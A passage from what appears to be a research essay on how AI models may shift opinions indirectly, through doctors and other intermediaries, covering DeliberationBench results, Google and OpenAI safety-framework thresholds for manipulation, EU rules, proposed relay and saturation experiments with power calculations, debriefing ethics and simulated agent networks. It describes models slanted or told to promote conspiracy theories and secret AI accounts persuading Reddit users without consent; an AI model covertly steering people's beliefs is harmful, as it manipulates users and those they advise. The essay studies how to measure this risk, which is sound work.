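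*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the views of real people who talked to models that had no instructions to persuade. The study recruited 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models. The topics covered 65 policy proposals in all. A control group talked to the same models about travel.

After about ten minutes, 44% of participants who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers to questions about national politics differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average isn't comparable to the effects in persuasion experiments, because it counts changes in both directions and includes people who just happened to answer a little differently the second time. The researchers describe the shifts as modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

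They also asked whether this influence was good or bad, using deliberative polling as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens receives balanced information, discusses a subject together and questions experts. Talking to a model tended to shift people's views in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. This is reassuring about those models and subjects, though a model could produce a similar shift by less legitimate means. The method could also help evaluate indirect persuasion, by testing whether patients ended up with views they might have reached after a good discussion.

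### What company and EU rules cover

Google's safety rules set critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the Google DeepMind post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that the manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in "direct human-AI interactions". The official text in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers instead to changes "over the course of interactions with the model". Google calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

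Both wordings restrict whose beliefs count. If a campaign used a model to convince a thousand doctors of something dangerous, the change in the doctors' beliefs would count, and presumably so would the harm to patients who took their advice. But a change in the patients' own beliefs wouldn't count, however large. A model that changed each doctor's beliefs only slightly could therefore stay below the threshold even if the doctors then influenced many people. Google also classifies manipulation as a form of misuse, so an unintended bias in a model doesn't fit the threshold well.

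Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach this level, because it thinks manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Indirect persuasion probably does harm slowly too. It's less certain that society can defend itself against it, because people can't easily guard against an AI's influence when they hear the argument from their own doctor.

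OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company handles persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations uncovered the Russian campaign that hired unwitting researchers in Latin America. They can find an operator who works through intermediaries, but they aren't designed to detect a lean that spreads through doctors without an operator.

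OpenAI's old framework had reserved its highest persuasion rating for a model whose content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on certain beliefs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasoning for the change unconvincing and argued that the need for a response from society didn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

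*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework again after a model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still lists only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

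But OpenAI does cover manipulation in a separate document. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety policy under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy that the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the Code's third draft, lists the same four risks.

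Akbulut and colleagues note that EU rules define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A rule based on results could protect listeners better than one based on conversations with a model, because a patient who follows bad advice is harmed whether or not she ever used the AI. But someone would still have to show that the advice came from a model, and no standard evaluation does that.

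### The trouble with short attitude trials

Communication researchers Wardle, Brown and Scales raise a broader objection in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (July 2026). They argue that most studies reduce persuasion to a short-term change in attitude, and prefer to treat it as a process that unfolds over time and includes changes in what people do and where they look for information. They consider randomised trials essential for identifying causes but insufficient on their own.

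They mainly object that trials treat a chatbot as though everyone received the same message from the same source, when each conversation is different and people have very different ideas about what they are talking to. One person may think a chatbot draws on all available knowledge, while another sees it as a company's mouthpiece. When Wardle and colleagues analysed transcripts from an experiment on conspiracy theories, they found that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

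The criticism applies more to explaining an effect than to measuring it. A randomised trial doesn't need identical conversations to estimate the average effect of talking to a chatbot, because chance decides who talks to it. But an average can hide the fact that some people moved the other way. If 60 people move 10 points towards the chatbot's position and 40 move 5 points away from it, the average is a gain of 4. Those 40 matter for indirect persuasion because some of them may warn their friends about the chatbot.

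An intermediary's beliefs about a chatbot might also affect what they do with its argument. A doctor who thinks of the chatbot as a medical library may repeat its conclusions with more confidence than one who thinks of it as a salesman, even if their survey answers shifted by the same amount. A trial could test this by asking doctors, before they use the chatbot, how they think it works, and then reading what they tell their patients.

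### Who and what the evaluations leave out

The most obvious omission is that these trials measure participants' own views before and after they talk to a model, but not the views of their friends, patients or readers. The trials also seldom record whether participants repeat anything from the conversation. The social media posts that people wrote after discussing conspiracy theories are a partial exception, but nobody published them.

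Participants usually answer only for themselves. In the DeepMind study, they chose a supplement they might take, not one to recommend to customers. A pharmacist might think harder about the side effects, or might have less time to think about them. The farming trial is the closest test of professional advice, but companies don't routinely repeat it with new models.

Most trials also give participants the AI's full argument and usually tell them they are talking to an AI. The doctor's patient hears only part of the argument, with no sign that it came from an AI.

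Current evaluations also don't measure group decisions, and there is some evidence that these would turn out differently. Hewitt and colleagues found that people's views on national politics were slightly more spread out after they talked to models one at a time, by 0.11 points on the 10-point scale. In the deliberative polls, the spread had narrowed by 0.13 points. Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together in the polls but not in the conversations with models. The increase in spread wasn't clearly different from that in the control group, and deliberative polls provide experts and balanced materials as well as discussion. Still, researchers can't assume that a health board would reach the same decision together as its seven members would after each talked to a chatbot separately.

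### Errors in both directions

Evaluations underestimate an AI's influence when they leave out the people users later talk to, and overestimate it when they pay participants to talk to the AI, because most people would never have had that conversation. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, for instance, hidden persuasion during ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of one arranged conversation. Which error is larger depends on who uses the model and what they use it for.

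Suppose an evaluation pays people to discuss the stove ban with a model, and they move 10 points on average. If only 2% of the model's users would ever discuss the ban with it, the average effect in ordinary use is 0.2 points per user. If each person who has the conversation also moves five friends by 1 point each, the conversation produces 15 points of movement instead of 10, but the total is still only 0.3 points per user. The 10-point result therefore overstates the model's influence more than thirtyfold.

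The same result might hold for doctors whose health board has asked for their opinion. If half of them discuss the ban with the model, and each of these moves 10 points and then moves 30 patients by 1 point each, the model produces 40 points of change for every doctor who consults it, or 20 for every doctor in the town. The evaluation's figure of 10 is then half the true one. All these numbers except the 10 points could be badly wrong, and the standard evaluations provide almost none of them.

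Other features of the trials bias the results in either direction. Trials that tell a model to persuade probably overstate how persuasive it would be unprompted. Those that measure views immediately afterwards usually overstate the effect that remains by the time of a vote. Evaluations that avoid controversial or personal subjects for ethical reasons could miss cases where people strongly resist persuasion or are unusually vulnerable to it.

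### Why evaluators start with the user

Evaluators have good reasons to measure direct persuasion first. It costs less, because they don't have to find and question the people each participant later talks to. The result is also easier to interpret. If a patient in a test of indirect persuasion doesn't change her mind after seeing her doctor, the model may have failed to convince him, he may have forgotten to mention the ban, or she may disagree with him.

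Companies also need results before they release a model, when it has no ordinary users and no listeners to study. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing counts of manipulative tactics, that a model's behaviour is what evaluators can reliably observe at that stage. A developer that updates its models every few weeks can't wait months to see what doctors tell their patients.

People usually have to adopt an AI's view before they pass it on to others, so a model that has no effect on its users is unlikely to have much effect on their friends.

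The model with the largest direct effect may not have the largest indirect one, because the arguments that convince people aren't always the ones they repeat. A model could also have a small effect on people's attitudes but a large effect on the advice they give. In the farming trial, for example, a survey of the analysts' views on farm policy might have detected no effect. A direct test would be a more useful first check if it asked doctors which measure of air pollution they would choose, as well as whether they liked the ban.

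## Experiments that measure influence passed on by people

Evaluators who want to include listeners could borrow much of their method from political science, where researchers have measured how a message affects people who never saw or heard it. *No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, 2018) did this for partisan television news, which has a fairly small audience in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to watch partisan coverage, then had viewers and non-viewers talk in small groups. The non-viewers' opinions also shifted, though the effect depended on whether a group contained members of one party or both. The researchers concluded that studies of viewers alone may have significantly underestimated the influence of partisan news.

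The researchers arranged these discussions, so the experiment can't show how often viewers would have raised the subject themselves. In the two experiments in *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) let participants decide whether to raise it. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a pitch for recycling, chosen at random. Nickerson then compared turnout among the voters who had not come to the door.

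The recycling pitch served as a placebo. If the control households had received no visit, there would have been no way to tell which of the two voters would have answered the door and which would have been the listener. Any test of indirect persuasion faces this problem. The placebo solved it by making it possible to identify both people in every household in the comparison. An equivalent AI experiment would have the control group's doctors talk to the same model about a different topic.

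According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a summary from an archive of graduate students' notes, the experiments took place in Denver and Minneapolis before the September 2002 primaries. People who heard an appeal to vote were 9.8 percentage points more likely to vote than people who heard about recycling. Between the two groups' housemates, the difference was 6.0 points. The archive's notes aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but 6.0 is 61% of 9.8, close to the 60% that Nickerson reports. A campaign that counted only the people its canvassers spoke to would have missed 38% of the extra votes.

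An AI's view of the stove ban would probably not spread from person to person as easily as voting does. Wikisum mentions two ways one person's voting could affect a housemate. They can share a ride to the polling station, and it is harder to skip voting when the other person goes. Neither gives a patient a reason to agree with her doctor about wood smoke.

Living together also seems to matter. Sinclair, McConnell and Green (2012), in *Detecting Spillover Effects*, tested mailings that encouraged people to vote. According to Dahlgaard's *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, the effect spread within households but not detectably between them. Influence may therefore spread less through trusted people who live elsewhere, as most patients' doctors do.

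### Building the AI version

A fairly simple experiment, which could be called a relay experiment, would replace the canvasser with an AI and measure the opinions of both the people who talk to the AI and the people they talk to afterwards.

1. Recruit intermediaries, along with several people whom each of them already advises or talks to. Fix these lists before anyone uses the AI, so that its lean can't affect who becomes a listener.
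2. Ask everyone about several subjects, including the one under study. Asking about only one would tell people what the experiment is about.
3. Randomly assign each intermediary a model that leans towards one option, a model that leans towards the other, or the same model on an unrelated subject.
4. Give the intermediaries a reason to use the model, such as preparing a short piece of advice, and measure their views afterwards.
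5. Let them talk to their listeners in their own words, without the AI's text.
6. Measure the listeners' views soon after the conversation and again some weeks later.

The third step extends the coin flip from Herdağdelen and colleagues' farming trial to people who advise someone else. As in that trial, the model can argue honestly for its option, so nobody has to spread a falsehood.

Researchers would need to check that the model follows its assignment. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information, it failed to advocate them in about 15% of conversations, and in those conversations belief fell by 14 points instead of rising. If the model fails in this way during a relay experiment, researchers should still count the intermediaries it talked to in their randomly assigned group. The model might refuse more often when people ask sharper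 questions, so removing those intermediaries would mean the rest were no longer a random selection.

The choice of intermediaries could also change the result. Across four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people. An experiment that recruited newcomers could therefore overstate how much a model would influence a doctor who has used it daily for two years. This finding concerns beliefs about conspiracy theories, and nobody knows whether frequent users would also be less likely to pass a view on.

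In the fifth step, the researchers must decide whether to tell doctors to discuss the stove ban with their patients. If they tell every doctor to do so, they learn how persuasive the conversations are but not whether they would have happened anyway. If they leave the doctors alone, most may never mention the ban. The researchers can instead use a second coin flip to decide which doctors are told to raise the subject. Suppose patients move 4 points when doctors have to discuss the ban and 1 point when doctors can choose. If the voluntary conversations are as persuasive as the required ones, about a quarter of the patients whose doctors had a choice had one. Recordings or short diaries could check that estimate, although doctors who know that researchers are listening may choose their words more carefully.

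It is hard to keep listeners from having direct contact with the AI. A patient may ask a chatbot whether her doctor is right. The doctor may also send her a paragraph he copied from the model, which would make the persuasion direct. Researchers can't prevent all of this, but they can ask listeners about it afterwards and compare what the doctors sent with what the model wrote.

### The listener effect and pass-through

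The listener effect is the difference in average view between listeners whose intermediaries used the slanted model and listeners whose intermediaries used the model for something else. The averages include everyone on the original lists, even patients whose doctor forgot to mention the ban. If researchers counted only the patients who remembered a conversation, they would be comparing people who had talked about the ban with a control group in which most people had not, and people who talk about it may differ in other ways.

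Pass-through is the effect on listeners divided by the effect on intermediaries. If the model moves intermediaries by 10 points and their listeners by 2, pass-through is 0.2. If each intermediary has five listeners, the direct change of 10 points and the indirect change of 5 × 2 = 10 points add up to 20 points per intermediary. A test that measured only the people who used the AI would capture half of that total. It would capture 10 of 14 points with two listeners per intermediary, and 10 of 50 with twenty.

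The listener effect is causal because a coin flip decided which model the intermediary used. The pass-through ratio measures how much a change in a doctor's view changes patients' views only if the AI affects patients solely by changing the view that the researchers measured in the doctor. In that case, a ratio of 0.2 means that moving a doctor by 10 points, by any method, moves each patient by 2.

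Pass-through can mislead when a doctor already strongly supports the ban. He might rate it 95 out of 100 before using the model and 96 afterwards. But the model has given him a vivid comparison between a stove and a lorry, which he now uses with every patient, and his patients move 2 points. Pass-through, the patients' shift divided by the doctor's, is 2/1, or 2, which suggests that the patients were persuaded twice as much as he was. In fact, the AI gave him a better argument for a view he already held. Conversely, a doctor may repeat the model's case because it is the easiest thing to say, without ever coming to believe it.

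Nickerson's 60% figure raises the same issue. It can be read as the effect of one person's voting on another's only if we assume that the canvasser influenced the housemate solely by getting the first person to vote. But the first person might have mentioned Tuesday's election over dinner, then stayed at home while the housemate voted.

When the assumption fails, pass-through still describes what happened with that model and those intermediaries, but it can't predict what would have happened if a colleague or a newspaper had changed the doctor's mind instead. Researchers could make the assumption more plausible by measuring several things about the intermediary, such as which arguments he can recall, how confident he is and whether he plans to bring the subject up.

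Without the randomised comparison, a correlation between changes in doctors' views and changes in their patients' views would not measure pass-through. A doctor and his patients breathe the same air and may read the same local paper. If the paper ran a story about wood smoke during the experiment, their views would all change together without any of them influencing one another.

### How many people it takes

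Small effects are expensive to measure. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is approximately:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a direct effect of 10 points takes 15.7 × (25/10)², or about 98 people in each group. Detecting a listener effect of 2 points takes 15.7 × (25/2)², or about 2,450 people in each group. The effect is a fifth as large, so the experiment needs 25 times as many people.

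Even that is too few, because five patients of the same doctor all heard about the ban from one man, who may have explained it unusually well or forgotten half of it. Their responses aren't independent, so they provide less information than responses from five patients with different doctors. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, lists this loss of information among the main issues when researchers assign treatments to groups but measure individuals.

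The size of the loss depends on the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how much more alike two people in the same group are than two people from different groups. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they are identical. To allow for it, researchers multiply the sample by:

1 + (listeners per intermediary − 1) × correlation

If each intermediary has five listeners and the correlation is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.2. Each group then needs 2,940 listeners instead of 2,450, and 588 intermediaries to reach them. An experiment with two groups would therefore need 1,176 intermediaries and 5,880 listeners.

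More listeners per intermediary would reduce the number of intermediaries, but with diminishing returns.

| Listeners per intermediary | Intermediaries per group | Listeners per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 588 | 2,940 |
| 20 | 239 | 4,778 |
| 100 | 146 | 14,578 |

At this correlation, the experiment needs at least 123 doctors per group, however many patients each doctor has. With only ten doctors, the results would mostly reflect those particular doctors, even if they had 20,000 patients between them.

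Two changes could make the experiment much cheaper. One is to compare two models with opposite leans, instead of comparing one of them with an unrelated conversation. If each model moves people equally far in its own direction, the difference between listeners doubles from 2 points to 4, and the required sample falls to a quarter, about 740 listeners and 147 intermediaries per group. But this comparison can't show how far either model moved people from where they would otherwise have been, and the whole difference might come from one model.

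The other is to adjust for listeners' earlier answers, since most of the variation in people's opinions about a stove ban existed before the experiment. If their answers before and after correlate at 0.8, this adjustment removes 64% of the variation, and the 2,450 falls to about 880 before any allowance for clustering. But a patient who has just answered a survey about stoves may ask her doctor about them, so the survey should cover other subjects too.

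Estimates of pass-through will be less precise than estimates of either effect used to calculate it. In the experiment with 588 intermediaries and 2,940 listeners per group, a listener effect of 2 points would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The confidence interval for a pass-through of 0.2 would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Researchers could then conclude that the AI influenced listeners, but they couldn't tell whether the combined change in each intermediary's five listeners was a quarter of the intermediary's own change or almost twice as large as it.

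The first relay experiments will probably not use doctors, because it would be hard to find 1,176 who would let researchers question their patients. Ordinary people who each bring a few friends or colleagues are easier to recruit. Studying them would be a reasonable test of whether a view that came from an AI can pass between people at all, but it would reveal less about the effect of a trusted professional's standing.

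### Separating the message from the messenger

A relay experiment would show how much listeners changed their views, but not why. When a doctor passes on an AI's case for the stove ban, his patients hear a shorter and probably weaker argument, but from someone they trust. These two differences could cancel out, leaving patients about as persuaded as people who talk to the AI themselves. One might then wrongly conclude that neither the argument nor the speaker mattered.

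Researchers can separate the effect of a message's true author from the effect of its named source by varying the two independently. Each listener reads either the AI's full argument or the doctor's retelling of it, with either the AI's name or the doctor's at the top. The table gives invented results, in points of movement towards the ban.

| Text | Under the AI's name | Under the doctor's name |
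|---|---|---|
| The AI's full argument | 8 | 10 |
| The doctor's retelling | 3 | 5 |

In this example, the AI's wording adds 5 points and the doctor's name adds 2. In ordinary indirect persuasion, the doctor gives his own version under his own name, and patients move 5 points. That is 3 fewer than if they had read the AI's argument under the AI's name, because the retelling loses 5 points and the doctor's name adds back only 2. An AI company deciding which risk to study would want to know whether the wording or the name has the larger effect, but existing label experiments measure only the effect of the name.

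The doctor's name might also matter more for one text than for the other. Two sentences about asthma may persuade a patient only because her doctor wrote them, while she may not care who collected twelve well-explained studies. To test for this, researchers compare how much the name adds to the persuasiveness of each text. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so a small experiment could easily miss it.

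This design works with written messages because researchers can put any name on them. In a spoken conversation, the words are harder to separate from the speaker. Researchers could have the doctor record both the AI's full argument and his own version on video, but reading out 300 of someone else's words may make him sound less like the man his patients trust.

### When the control group hears about it

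Experiments on direct persuasion usually assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Researchers call such an effect interference. Sinclair and colleagues describe communication between participants as both a problem and an opportunity for field experiments, because it blurs the line between treated and untreated people.

Suppose an AI moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, and they discuss the subject with friends in the control group, who move 2 points as a result. Researchers who compare the two groups will find a difference of 8 points. They will underestimate the direct effect by a fifth and miss the indirect effect, because the comparison subtracts the control group's 2-point shift.

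The experiment can also overestimate the chatbot's effect. If control participants hear that their friends spent the afternoon talking to a pushy chatbot and move 2 points against its position out of irritation, the measured difference is 12 points instead of 10. Treated participants may also talk mainly to one another and strengthen each other's new views, so part of the chatbot's apparent effect comes from their friends.

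Most experiments on AI persuasion probably avoid this interference because they recruit strangers from across a country who have no reason to meet. It would be much more likely among the staff of one hospital. Two doctors might talk over lunch and discover that the same model had recommended opposite measures of air pollution to them, which would contaminate the control group and reveal the experiment. Researchers can reduce the risk by assigning everyone in a hospital the same lean, but they then need more hospitals.

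EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* warns that most papers on interference choose examples where it occurs, and that effects on other people are sometimes surprisingly weak. For example, the mailing experiment by Sinclair and colleagues detected no effect on neighbours. The guide also notes that measuring interference always requires assuming that some of it is absent. To detect an effect on the control group, researchers need to compare it with people the treatment could not have reached.

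### Varying how many people use the AI

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) analyses a way to find such people. Researchers divide participants into separate groups, such as villages or schools. They randomly choose each group's saturation, the share of its members who will receive the treatment, and then randomly choose which members those will be. Members of groups with a saturation of zero are the pure controls. Untreated people in the other groups are within-cluster controls, who may hear about the treatment from their neighbours.

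The table shows how this could work for a chatbot that argues for the stove ban. The researchers assign the chatbot to no one in some towns, to 20% of people in others and to 80% in the rest. The results are invented and show the change in points compared with the towns with no users.

| Share of residents who talk to the AI | Change among those who do | Change among those who don't | Difference within the town | Average for the whole town |
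|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to measure | 0 | none to measure | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8.8 |

The AI changed users' views by the same amount in every town. Where more people used it, non-users' views also changed more, because they heard more from their friends. This narrowed the gap between users and non-users, so comparing the two groups within each town would make the AI seem less persuasive where more people used it. The effect on non-users shows up only in a comparison with towns where nobody used the AI.

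The last column shows what an election campaign or a regulator would care about. When a fifth of the town talks to the AI and moves 10 points, direct persuasion alone would raise the town's average by 2 points. The other 0.8 points of the 2.8-point rise come from the 80% of residents who never used the AI. Baird and colleagues call the difference in averages between a treated group and an untreated one the total causal effect.

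This design could also test whether people need to hear a view from several others before they adopt it. In the table, non-users move in proportion to the number of users, as they would if each conversation added a little. If they had moved 0 points in the towns with 20% users and 5 points in the towns with 80%, that would suggest a threshold. An experiment that treated half of the residents in some towns and nobody in the others could show that non-users had moved, but could not distinguish between these two patterns.

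Baird and colleagues prove that the more a design varies the treated share across towns to measure effects on other people, the less power it has to detect the simple average effect of treatment. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, so when treatment is concentrated in certain towns, it is harder to separate its effect from the effects of whatever else those towns have in common.

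Choosing the shares well can recover some of the loss. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog says that researchers often find it natural to put a third of participants in the treated group and a third in each kind of control group, but that this isn't always the best division. The post also introduces software for calculating the power of a planned design. *Robust signal maximization in spillover experiments* (2026) uses mathematics to find the design that performs best under the least favourable conditions. If people don't affect one another, the best design randomises individuals independently. If people respond to the treated share of the whole group, it treats everyone or no one in each group. If each person responds to the average treatment of everyone else in the group, the best design is a mixture of the two.

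Researchers must also state which population the share refers to. Baird and colleagues give the example of a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those, so it treated only 20% of the neighbourhood. Likewise, if a quarter of a town's doctors join an experiment and 80% of them receive a slanted model, a patient who consults a doctor at random has a one in five chance of seeing one who received it.

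Almost every town now has AI users, so residents of the control towns will have chatbots too, and those chatbots may have a lean of their own. Researchers can randomise the lean of a model they supply, but they can't create a control town without AI. They would therefore measure the effect of the supplied model's lean on top of whatever people already use, and this effect will look smaller if participants in the treated towns also consult their usual chatbot.

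A relay experiment follows known pairs of people, so it can show what a doctor said and how his patient responded, but it misses anything that reaches her from elsewhere. A varied-saturation experiment compares towns. It includes every route by which the AI's view might reach a resident, including friends of friends, but can't distinguish between them. It is also far more expensive. If a town's residents are very alike, the town counts as little more than one observation, so a study of thirty towns could have 10,000 participants and still be too small.

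### Consent and debriefing

In the United States, public records show who voted, so researchers can measure turnout among participants' housemates without contacting them. There are no such records of opinions, so an experiment on indirect persuasion has to question the people its participants talk to. Questioning these people makes them participants too, and the experiment exposes them to an influence that the researchers deliberately created, so they should have the chance to refuse. The secret AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView drew criticism largely because nobody there had agreed to be part of an experiment.

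Full disclosure in advance would change the result, though, because a patient who knows that an AI may have slanted her doctor's opinion will listen to him differently. As a reasonable compromise, researchers can tell all participants that the study is about how people discuss local questions, that some of them will use AI to prepare, and that the researchers will explain the rest at the end. The comparison between groups stays fair because everyone hears the same thing, even if the warning makes them all a little more careful than usual.

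Experiments involving doctors and other professionals have a further problem. A patient is entitled to advice that no experimenter has tampered with, and she may trust her doctor less after learning that he unwittingly helped spread a slanted view. The doctor could fairly complain too, so researchers should tell him from the start that his model may favour one side, even if they don't say which. Such warnings did not reduce the shift in people's opinions in the earlier experiments with writing assistants, so they might weaken the effect less than researchers fear.

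Debriefing can work well for people who talked to the AI themselves. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, then corrected its own false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory rose by about 14 points and then fell by 19, ending almost 6 points below where it began. In the second, it ended about 3 points below where it began.

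This is encouraging for a relay experiment but incomplete, because the correction came immediately, from the source of the false claims, to the person who had heard them. If researchers debrief only the doctor, his five patients still believe what he told them, and he may be too embarrassed to call them. The researchers need to contact every listener directly, and each listener should be able to withdraw their answers even if the intermediary doesn't.

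When the AI has argued honestly for one of two defensible options, there is no false claim to correct. Participants should instead see the best case for the other option. Researchers should then measure opinions again, because the debriefing could push participants too far the other way, as in the conspiracy experiments, where they ended up several points below their starting view.

Listeners may repeat what they heard to people outside the experiment, whom researchers can't debrief. The longer researchers wait to debrief the listeners, the more people will hear it, but an experiment that ends the same evening can't show whether the effect lasts or spreads. The best solution is to choose a subject where influence that spreads beyond the experiment would do little harm. Using false claims about vaccines would be indefensible, and a real vote on a stove ban would also be a poor choice because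 the experiment might affect the result.

Participants could instead advise their friends on which of two similar local charities should receive a small donation from the research budget. Because the choice is real, researchers can observe what listeners do as well as what they say. They can make up the difference to the other charity afterwards. But the choice doesn't involve anyone's politics or heating bills, so friends might follow each other's advice more readily than they would on the stove ban, or might not bother to discuss it. Researchers would need a second experiment on a mildly contested subject to find out which.

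## Simulated networks and traces of AI in human speech

Relay experiments need thousands of participants, and researchers have to question every listener. Two other kinds of evidence are cheaper. Researchers can replace the participants with language models and watch a view spread among them, or search what people have already said and written for signs of an AI's influence.

### Networks of AI agents

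*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations in which a language model played every participant. The agents interacted in five networks of 18 to 42 members, copied from real groups of Twitter users. The agent with the most followers was instructed to argue for a policy, and in half the simulations a second agent argued against it. Over ten rounds, the other agents read a feed and could post, comment, repost or do nothing.

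After each round, the researchers gave every agent a question with seven possible answers, scored from 0 to 1. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the scores. An agent split evenly between the middle answer (0.50) and the next one up (0.67) would score about 0.58.

The researchers counted how often each agent saw a persuader's message directly and how often it saw one relayed by another agent on the persuader's side. When two persuaders competed, each direct message from the policy's opponent was associated with a shift of 0.004 to 0.007 against the policy, depending on the model. The shift per relayed message ranged from about a tenth of the direct one in one model to roughly the same size in another. Over a whole simulation, the opponent's relayed messages added up to a shift of 0.015 to 0.053, compared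 with 0.22 to 0.32 for direct ones.

This only partly measures indirect persuasion, because the relayed messages included reposts and quotations, which pass on the persuader's own words. The researchers also didn't randomise which agents saw what, and agents close to a persuader in the network started out closer to its view. When there was only one persuader, the number of messages an agent had seen hardly predicted how its view changed.

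A single persuader did worst in the most densely connected network, where 22 to 52% of agents moved towards the persuader by at least 0.1, compared with 69 to 83% in the other networks. Threshold models also predict that too many contacts can stop a change from spreading, but one dense network is weak evidence for this.

An intermediary's new view matters to listeners only if it affects what the intermediary does next. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion affects what AI agents do next. They tried to argue an agent out of its position on a subject such as climate geoengineering, then gave it an unrelated task, such as researching ways to quit smoking. After a persuasive conversation, agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns.

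The researchers call this persuasion propagation, but a change of mind probably did not cause it. Agents took 61 seconds on average after a neutral conversation, 96 after a persuasive one, and 83 with no earlier conversation. So nearly two thirds of the gap between neutral and persuasive conversations arose because agents worked faster after a neutral conversation than after none. Agents that kept their original position also behaved much like those that gave it up.

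The combinations of agent personality and persuasive tactic that changed an agent's position more often did not reliably produce larger changes in its work. Most of the experiments used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, so larger models may differ. But people's beliefs about conspiracy theories also poorly predicted what they would post, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the intermediary who is easiest to convince will pass on the most.

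### Checking a simulated person against real ones

Language models can be unstable stand-ins for people. When Jeong and colleagues used no persuasive tactic, GPT-4.1 nano still changed its stated position and kept the new one in 52% of trials. With tactics, it did so in 63 to 69% of trials, so counting every change as persuasion would mostly measure noise.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones. The researchers had GPT-5 argue with human participants, who rated their belief again after every message. They sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups. In 44 of them the participant's belief barely changed, and in the other 40 it changed a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

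They then built a simulated person around a small network of beliefs. For the stove ban, one belief might be that wood smoke worsens asthma, and a message that strengthened it would also raise support for the ban. A language model picks out the claims in each message and writes the replies, but the network's rules determine how much each belief changes. The table compares this simulation with a language model told only to play a person.

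| Check | Belief network | Plain language model | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation seemed to an AI judge (0 to 100) | 81 | 65 | 80 |
| Error in predicting a particular person's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Difference in movement when the persuader argued for and against the same claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | not measured |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeated the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | not measured |

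In the second row, the figure for real people is the error when one participant is used to predict another who started with similar beliefs. The three numbers are so close that this check barely distinguishes the simulations. The first row depends on another language model's judgment.

The last row shows that the plain model's belief moved further when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 barely changed the plain model's belief, but repetition moved it by 89 points out of 100. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated the claim came second against the plain model and last against the belief network. Evaluators who used the wrong simulated doctor could easily misidentify the most persuasive model.

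A simulated change of mind may also have little to do with argument. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents changed their actions after receiving proposals from potential partners. A controlled replay showed that the proposals worked by presenting an option, not by persuading. A simulation of the doctor and his patient should therefore include patients who are told about the ban but hear no argument for it.

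Simulated people may be too virtuous as well. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared simulated respondents' ratings with human ratings of a doctor who discovers a colleague's billing fraud and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. If models also overstate virtue when they play intermediaries, simulated doctors might admit to using AI more readily than real ones would.

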